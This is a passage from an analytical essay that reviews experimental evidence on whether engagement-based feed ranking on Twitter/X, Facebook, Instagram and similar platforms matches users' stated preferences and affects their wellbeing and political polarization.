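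Outsiders can measure some of this too. Researchers auditing Twitter asked users about individual posts, and self-control experiments have tested whether people want help limiting their own use. Chen and colleagues found that people know things about their own tastes that their behaviour doesn't reveal. MovieLens, a film-rating site, had asked members to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases where a member later rated the film, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own forecasts and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. But members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, which supports the engineer's complaint about asking. A rating also measures only whether someone liked the film, which is just part of whether they were glad to have spent the evening on it.

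None of this produces a single number for alignment, and cancellations are still hard to interpret. A person who cancels might have wanted comedies all along, or might have found they no longer needed Netflix. The company would have to ask them. The engineer did make one point that fits the model well. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched, and paying for another month is a more deliberate decision than letting the next episode play.

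### The charge of paternalism

Claiming that people don't want what they choose can sound like an excuse for choosing on their behalf. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015) presents this dispute in the context of regulation in general. Hunt Allcott and Cass Sunstein defended rules that correct internalities, the harms people cause themselves through poor choices. Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley replied that letting regulators control consumers "for their own good" detaches policy from any objective notion of the public good. The GW Regulatory Studies Center also criticized Allcott and Sunstein for abandoning the usual practice of inferring preferences from decisions and relying instead on implausible assumptions, such as that all consumers share the same bias.

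The objection is strongest against an outsider who overrules users. It is much weaker against a tool like Barua and colleagues' extension, which follows each user's requests and lets them change their mind. The objection also doesn't make engagement a neutral default, since someone at the company has already decided how much a reply should count. And a person can think that feeds serve users badly without wanting a regulator to redesign them. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on everyone sharing a bias, and they point out that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble.

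The model assumes that the impulsive self's enjoyment of an item adds nothing to the user's welfare unless the deliberate self also values the item. Someone who thinks a silly video at midnight is worth something just because it was fun will count the user's loss as smaller, and the model can't be used to prove them wrong.

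## Whether engagement ranking shows people what they say they want

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed can hold people's attention by serving them well or by wasting their time, and engagement alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers can learn more by showing people the posts a ranking picked for them alongside the posts they would have seen without it, then asking which they wanted. This separates the effect of the ranking from everything else about a platform, such as its notifications or the friends who use it.

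### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran this test on Twitter. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American users who said they used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's Twitter-ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers built a chronological feed from the ten newest tweets by accounts the person followed.

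Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, what emotions the author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of an outcome among tweets in the chronological feed. The last column uses each difference to estimate roughly how often a random ranked tweet would score higher than a random chronological one, counting ties as half and assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

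| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | 57% |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | 58% |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | 53% |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 | 45% |

Overall, users in the audit slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Of the political tweets that the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

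A lead of 0.06 SD is still a poor result for so much engineering, since a chronological feed doesn't select tweets for quality. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. The ranking therefore increased use but barely increased how much people said they valued the tweets. Minutes and ratings have no common unit, so the two increases can't be compared exactly.

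The ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted the rise in happiness but expected the other three emotions to fall. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for whether users come back, and that people come back to things that cheer them up. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked a strong reaction of any kind, as one would expect from a system trained to predict reactions.

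### What happened when users' answers set the order

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed for each person. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them. The ten highest-scoring tweets became the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than Twitter's ranking.

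The drawback of this improvement was that the new feed became less partisan almost entirely by showing people fewer tweets from the other political side. It was also less hostile, mainly because it dropped tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. In Twitter's ranked feed, 16% of political tweets came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

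People who prefer not to read attacks on themselves aren't misjudging their own interests. The harm falls mostly on public debate, so it is closer to an externality than an internality. It may also be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and didn't show people more from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side, which readers might welcome.

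### Hiding toxic posts

In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people tend to engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking a platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. If so, a ranking that maximizes engagement will favour some posts that people would rather not have seen.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when such posts are hidden. They had 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks in the summer of 2022. The extension hid any text that software predicted at least two in ten people would find toxic, meaning rude or hostile. In a 2023 draft, the researchers reported that 6.6% of the content on people's screens met this standard.

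Jiménez Durán reported in ProMarket that people whose extension hid toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations, and users made up for some of the drop by spending more time on other sites such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic. The platforms' software kept selecting as much toxic content for their feeds as before.

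The drop in use could mean that people missed something they valued, or that they were no longer being baited. To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment that showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, since a higher price would suggest that they disliked the material. By this measure, only some of the toxic posts left people worse off. Toxicity therefore attracts clicks without reliably adding value, but the experiment doesn't show that people would be better off if all of it were removed.

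*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analysed two much larger trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, and found no effect on use. The filter in the second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95%, yet people visited, read and posted as much as before. But Nextdoor's filter hid only posts with a toxicity score of at least 0.70, whereas the browser extension's cutoff was 0.2. Posts that met Nextdoor's cutoff made up only about one in 1,700 of those that unfiltered users saw. The result suggests that a platform can hide its few worst posts without losing any use. It is weak evidence about what would happen if a platform also hid the milder rudeness that made up much more of what people saw in the browser experiment.

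Turning off personalization has a much larger effect. Kalra (2024) replaced the ranking with randomly chosen posts in an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. People saw 27% less content attacking minorities, but they also used the platform 35% less. A later version of the paper, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), attributes the drop in sharing of toxic posts more to people viewing fewer posts than to people being less inclined to share toxic ones. Random selection removes posts that users would have liked along with the hateful ones, so the 35% drop doesn't measure the appeal of hate. It does suggest that the ranking had been showing people many posts they at least chose to watch.

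### Quick choices and slow ones

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) offers one reason a ranking might differ from what people want. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones, so software that learns from snap decisions should pick up more prejudice. The paper compares two Facebook systems. People scroll through the News Feed fairly automatically, but they think a little before choosing someone from People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends.

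A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute reports that the News Feed tended to rank posts higher when people said they wanted to see them. But among posts that people wanted equally, it ranked those from friends of another race or religion lower. White users, for example, were less likely to see posts from their Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to see posts from their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in friend suggestions.

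The theory predicts this, but the two systems also differ in other ways, such as whether they rank posts or people. Facebook also didn't randomly assign users to choose quickly or slowly, so the comparison makes the explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others.

The results also seem to conflict with the Twitter audit. Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference would show people more from other racial and religious groups, while Milli and colleagues found that it would show them less from the other political party. Milli and colleagues suggest that people avoid political opponents partly on purpose, which could explain the difference. If so, ranking by stated preference would correct only the habits people don't endorse. For example, someone may be sorry to learn that they scroll past a Black friend's posts without thinking, but may say they meant to scroll past posts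 from the other party.

### The values in X's feed

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, looked at what kinds of values a feed promotes. They used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and achievement, and had the language model GPT-4o score how strongly each post expressed each one, from 0 to 6. They then calculated each value's strength in a feed, giving more weight to posts near the top:

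strength = sum over posts of (score ÷ log₂(position + 1))

In the scoring, the first post counts in full and the third counts half. The maximum score for a feed of 20 posts is about 42. Pleasure and novelty had the highest average scores of the 19 values, at 8.86 and 7.13. Values focused on the self averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values focused on society.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also gave 47 people a slider for each value and let them reorder their own feeds. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers concluded that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see.

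That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Sorting posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero, but that wouldn't show that people want alphabetical feeds. The sliders didn't account for whether a post was interesting or came from a close friend. In the study's two main experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants were asked to identify which of two feeds followed the chosen values. They succeeded in 76% of trials when the feed was ordered by one value from their questionnaire, and in 63% when they set the sliders themselves. The researchers didn't test which feed participants would rather use.

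The study also had no chronological feed for comparison, so pleasure and novelty may be common in X's feed simply because users write about them a lot. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than an individual human rater on exactly those two values. The study shows that a feed can follow the values users choose, and that users can often recognize the result. It offers only weak evidence that X's ranking works against those values.

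### Low-quality news and the crowd's reactions

An engagement ranking may also inherit a bias already present in how people react. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected almost 11 million posts that linked to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated each site's quality by combining the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared posts by the same user so that a popular account that often shared low-quality news wouldn't distort the result.

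On all seven platforms, a user's posts got more likes and shares when they linked to lower-quality sites. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's posts linking to the highest-quality sites. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it.

This study measured engagement, not ranking. The link between low quality and extra engagement was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so the algorithm can't be the whole explanation there. On X, the only platform with data on views, low quality was only a fifth as strongly linked to extra views as to extra engagement. X's software may have held some of these posts back, or the people who liked them may have had few followers to pass them on to. In either case, readers' reactions favoured worse sources, and training a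 ranking on those reactions could lead it to favour them too. The study is observational, however, and nobody asked the readers whether they were glad to have seen the articles.

### What a rating of one post leaves out

The best evidence on stated preferences remains the Twitter audit, but it has limits too. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has changed its ranking formula several times since. Rating twenty tweets in a row is tiring and unlike scrolling, where people skip most posts and may remember one or two. The researchers did get similar results, though, when they used only the first five tweets from each feed.

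The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers learn which posts get a response. Both feeds in the audit may therefore contain posts that exist because of the ranking. If so, the audit understates the ranking's full effect.

A more basic problem is that people rated tweets one at a time. Someone using the kind of moreish feed that Kleinberg and colleagues describe could reasonably say yes to every post and still end up worse off, because the question doesn't account for the time they spend on the feed. Researchers can use a survey of single posts to detect that a feed is showing people the wrong things, as the Twitter survey did with politics, but to detect that it is showing them too much, they have to ask about the whole visit or compare people who use the feed with people who stay away.

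## What the evidence says about wellbeing

Economists have paid tens of thousands of people to stay away from Facebook or Instagram and then asked them how they felt. These experiments measure the combined effect of everything involved in using a platform, including the ranking, friends' photographs, advertisements and the loss of time for other activities. The third premise of the argument from feeds is the narrower claim that harm came from the gap between engagement and users' interests. To test it, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change how it chooses or orders posts. Only a few have done this and also measured wellbeing.

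### Paying people to leave

The largest early experiment was *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The self-reported wellbeing of those who left improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much bigger project with Meta, which two of those economists later joined. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 US election, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off for all six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were offered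 money to leave, they had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

Some people in the six-week group logged back in. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of them used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this with a method that amounts roughly to:

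effect of staying off = difference between the groups ÷ share of use that the payment removed

For Facebook the share was 0.87, so a raw difference of about 0.052 SD becomes an effect of 0.060 SD.

| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD better | 0.044 SD better |
| Depression | 0.039 SD better | 0.026 SD better |
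| Anxiety | 0.028 SD better | 0.024 SD better |
| Time on the platform | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | no clear change |

The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is not significant once the researchers allow for the many other outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention in a review of 419 trials improved wellbeing by 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. Even so, it is striking that people felt slightly better without a free product they choose to use.

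People who left Instagram in the experiment spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Some of that time went to TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which also rank by engagement. The experiment therefore partly compares one ranked feed with others, and it can't show how people would feel without any ranked feeds.

It is also weak evidence about people who wouldn't consider leaving. Fewer than 1% of those Meta invited took part, and the researchers accepted only people willing to quit for $25 a week. The weighting corrects for differences in politics, education and platform use, but not for whatever else makes someone willing to quit. Still, Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week, and every estimate was an improvement. The smallest, 0.02 SD in a study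 of 151 people, was not statistically significant.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts suing Meta. According to the filings, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on the company's own deactivation study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then dropped the work and blamed the findings on negative press coverage of the company. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

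The two accounts are partly compatible. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and say that they do. This is a weakness in such studies, and one reason the election study paid its control group to leave too. But Meta's result points in the same direction as the published experiments, so the filings add more to what is known about Meta's conduct than to the evidence on wellbeing.

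### Facebook before it had a feed

Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. In its simplest form, their method is:

effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed

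Braghieri and colleagues found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at their college. They estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. Their method assumes that mental health at colleges with and without Facebook would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To check this, they allowed the two groups to follow different steady trends, and separately compared students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time. The harm grew with exposure, at least over the first two and a half years.

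This study measures the effect of Facebook arriving at a whole college, which changed everyone's social life at once. Experiments that pay individuals to leave cannot measure this, because a student who quits alone still lives among people who use Facebook and may miss invitations as a result.

Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, all of whom might feel that others were having a better time. The researchers found no significant evidence that the internet harmed students by disrupting their lives.

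Facebook had this effect without ranking anything by engagement. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the service in the study had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Evidently, a site that shows people their classmates' lives can make some of them unhappy whatever order it uses. Some of the improvement among people who left Facebook in 2020 may have come from no longer seeing other people's lives. Ranking might have made people compare themselves less favorably with others by pushing the most admired photographs to the top, but we can't determine whether it did from a study of 2004 to 2006.

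### The dispute over adolescents

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, makes the best-known case that the harm to young people is large. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media displaced play, sleep and time with friends in the early 2010s, and that this caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety, especially among girls. He relies partly on timing, since the rise began in several countries at about the time most teenagers got smartphones.

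The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a *Nature* review of the book that researchers who had searched for large effects had mostly found small, mixed or no associations, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. That percentage is the square of the correlation, so the correlation was only about 0.06 in size. Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge objected that combining all kinds of screen use, and boys with girls, hides a stronger link between social media and poor mental health in girls.

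A correlation, whether weak or strong, does not establish causation. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions. This casts doubt on much of the field, including a 2022 meta-analysis that pooled 226 correlational studies.

Their experiment offers Haidt some support. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large and not significant. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the evidence that the effect differed between groups was borderline. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, helped people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers detected no greater benefit for heavy users of either platform than for lighter users, although heavy users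 had given up more.

Young Americans' mental health has worsened by much more than any of these effects. Between 2008 and 2022, scores on a standard distress scale worsened by 0.37 SD among people aged 18 to 24. Leaving Instagram improved that age group's emotional state by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because five extra weeks without it are very different from a generation growing up with it. Braghieri and colleagues estimate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

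Haidt can fairly argue that experiments on individuals miss the benefit of a whole school giving up social media together. The college study is the best evidence for his view, but critics are right that its participants were college students using a site that no longer exists in that form. The election study included only adults, so neither study can settle the question for 13-year-olds.

*Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, a University of Bristol briefing, argues that policy should address the repeated exposure that recommenders create. It draws on interviews with 27 British adolescents aged 14 to 19, who shared their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. The interviews can show how these adolescents experience such exposure, but not how much it harms young people in general or whether the participants would have felt better with a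 different feed.

### Changing the ranking

The deactivation results don't set a ceiling on the harm that ranking does. The effect of using a platform combines the ranking with everything else:

effect of use = effect of the ranking + effect of everything else

If contact with friends makes people happier by 0.10 SD and the ranking makes them unhappier by 0.16 SD, a study of people who leave the platform will find only the 0.06 SD difference. The result could be the same if the ranking were harmless and seeing friends' lives caused all the harm, so only a test that changes the ranking can separate these cases.

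*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but switching it on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing.

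Only about 1,200 participants in the experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand and could show the effect of switching the algorithm on. For this group, the margins of error on the political results were about 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations. If the wellbeing estimate was similarly imprecise, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that X's ranking had a large effect on the average user's life satisfaction, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

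*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative ranking algorithms with the platforms' own. The team chose three from researchers' submissions and added two of its own. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two of the algorithms favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal across party lines or challenge stereotypes of each party. The fifth added news from credible sources.

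Taken together, these algorithms had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's post, adds that short in-feed surveys detected no effect either. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of 0.03 SD in political hostility, so it would probably have detected a wellbeing benefit as large as that of leaving Facebook, unless answers about wellbeing fluctuate much more than answers about hostility.

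This is some evidence against the view that people feel better as soon as a feed stops maximizing engagement. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feed there. Four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, and people may not enjoy a feed built to improve their attitude to the other party. The Twitter audit ordered posts by what each user said they wanted to see, but none of these algorithms did.

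### When a nicer feed made people feel worse

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, who led the earlier experiment on hiding toxic posts, has since tested how hiding them affects mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. A browser extension hid toxic posts for some users, a similar share of posts chosen at random for others, and nothing for the rest.

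People whose extension hid toxic posts became more anxious and depressed, by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so a disrupted feed was apparently not the only cause. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the researchers think this is because hostile posts also carry news of what friends and political allies are arguing about. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends. Participants also judged their own morals less favourably compared with other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

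If this result holds up, an engagement ranking that promotes some rude posts may be giving readers something they would miss, but I would be cautious about relying on the result.

The filter's estimated effect is more than twice the benefit of leaving Facebook entirely, even though it hid only a minority of posts and worked only on desktop computers. But the sample was small, and the much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which pushed toxic posts down for some of its participants, found no overall change in wellbeing. Researchers should repeat the experiment before platforms act on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't recommend abandoning moderation, because they measured only the effect on readers and not on the people whom toxic posts attack.

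One study of a real change in ranking points towards harm. Instagram replaced its chronological feed with an algorithmic one in 2016. In *The Dark Side of Social Media*, Mandile used a Dutch survey that questioned the same people before and after the change. She compared people who had Instagram accounts with people who used only other platforms, and reported that the algorithmic feed worsened mental health. One advantage of this comparison is that the change reached all Instagram users together. However, Instagram also launched Stories, its disappearing photos and videos, in 2016, and its users may have differed from other people in ways that affected their mental health in those years. The result is therefore harder to attribute to the ranking alone than it would be in a randomized experiment.

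### Time people would rather not spend

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed that keeps users wanting more harms them by taking time they would rather have spent elsewhere. Someone can lose an hour a day this way without becoming depressed, so measures of mood may miss most of the harm.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how much people reduced their app use when they could set their own limits. The study tracked about 2,000 American adults with Android phones as they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. In most cases, they couldn't immediately override a limit. Setting limits was optional, and people happy with their screen time would have had little reason to do it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The tool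 reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

A separate, randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. This suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more later.

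The researchers combined the two findings in a model. The limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day, and lower use would then weaken the habit and reduce use further. The model predicted a total reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, once the habit had fully adjusted. The researchers therefore attribute that share of use to self-control problems, and a 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, also called *Digital addiction*, still puts it at about a third. Only the 22-minute reduction comes directly from the experiment. The 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds, though most of the alternatives the researchers tried produced larger estimates.

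This is good evidence of an internality, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking caused it. The apps included web browsers, which don't rank the web to keep people browsing. People also misjudge how much they will eat and save. To learn how much of the 48 minutes is due to ranking, researchers would need to offer the same limits to people with ranked and unranked feeds and compare how much each group cuts back.

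Participants in both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones or using them longer than intended. Those paid to cut back also found it easier to concentrate. But even they reported no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression after giving up almost an hour a day.

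## What the evidence says about polarization

The third premise of the argument from feeds also covers harm to public life, and the harm critics name most often is polarization. Researchers usually study affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. They measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). According to figures collected by the blogger tecunningham (2023), the average US gap grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, a rise of 1.1 standard deviations.

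Some of this harm falls on the user, who may come away from a feed angry, but much of it is an externality. Suppose a post mocking the other party gives its reader 1 unit of benefit, and the reader's added contempt does 0.001 units of harm to each of 2,000 neighbours. The post does twice as much harm as good, but the reader has no reason to skip it or leave the app. Giving users more of what they want might add to the problem, since people in the Twitter audit wanted fewer posts from the other party than the ranking gave them.

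### Switching the ranking off

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led it with other academics and researchers from Meta. They gave a randomly chosen group of users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranking. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

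People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed and 53.7% of the ranked one.

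None of this detectably changed people's affective polarization, their views on issues or their political knowledge. The margin of error on affective polarization was about 0.03 SD, or roughly 0.7 degrees on the thermometer, so the experiment could have detected a small effect. Two related experiments on Facebook also found no change in polarization. One removed all reshared posts, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

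However, a chronological feed is an odd baseline for judging a ranking. A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* pointed out that it mixes posts from every page, group and friend without penalizing people who post constantly to get attention. Replacing Facebook's ranking with this particular alternative didn't reduce polarization in three months, but a ranking designed to reduce it might have done better.

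### The emergency changes at Facebook

Facebook's ranking also changed while the experiment was running. After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published study didn't mention them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to show that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

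The study had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the share under the ordinary ranking would have been only about 22% smaller. This probably overcorrects, because the measures began partway through the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

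Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported the original researchers' reply. They agreed that their results applied only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, noted that their paper had warned about this, and stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the measures, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

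The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation most. It affects the finding about polarization less directly, since Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure anyone's attitudes. But if the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment, which compared that feed with a chronological one, may have missed some of the effect of ordinary ranking.

### Switching the algorithm on

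The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, which found no significant effect on wellbeing, also measured political attitudes. About a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed at the start, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. They didn't need X's cooperation, so the company had no say in the design.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and moved an index of their attitudes to policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift in attitudes came mainly from Republicans and independents. Affective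 polarization and party identification didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more accounts run by conservative activists, and they would still see posts from those accounts after turning the ranking off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. Turning off the ranking for long-standing users, as the Meta experiment did, may therefore come too late to undo its effect.

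Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differed from other users in ways that made them easier to persuade. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

They also suggest that lasting follows could explain why people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized, while switching off the ranking in 2020 had no such effect. But tecunningham questions the 2018 result. The overall index of polarization fell by 0.16 SD, but much of that came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly.

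### Was it engagement that pushed X's users to the right?

The argument from feeds works only if optimizing for engagement caused the shift on X. The experiment can't establish that, because it compared X's whole ranking system with a chronological feed, and engagement was only part of that system.

The contents of the two feeds offer some support for the engagement explanation. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed showed more entertainment and political activists, and news organizations' posts fell from 27% of the feed to 11%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation.

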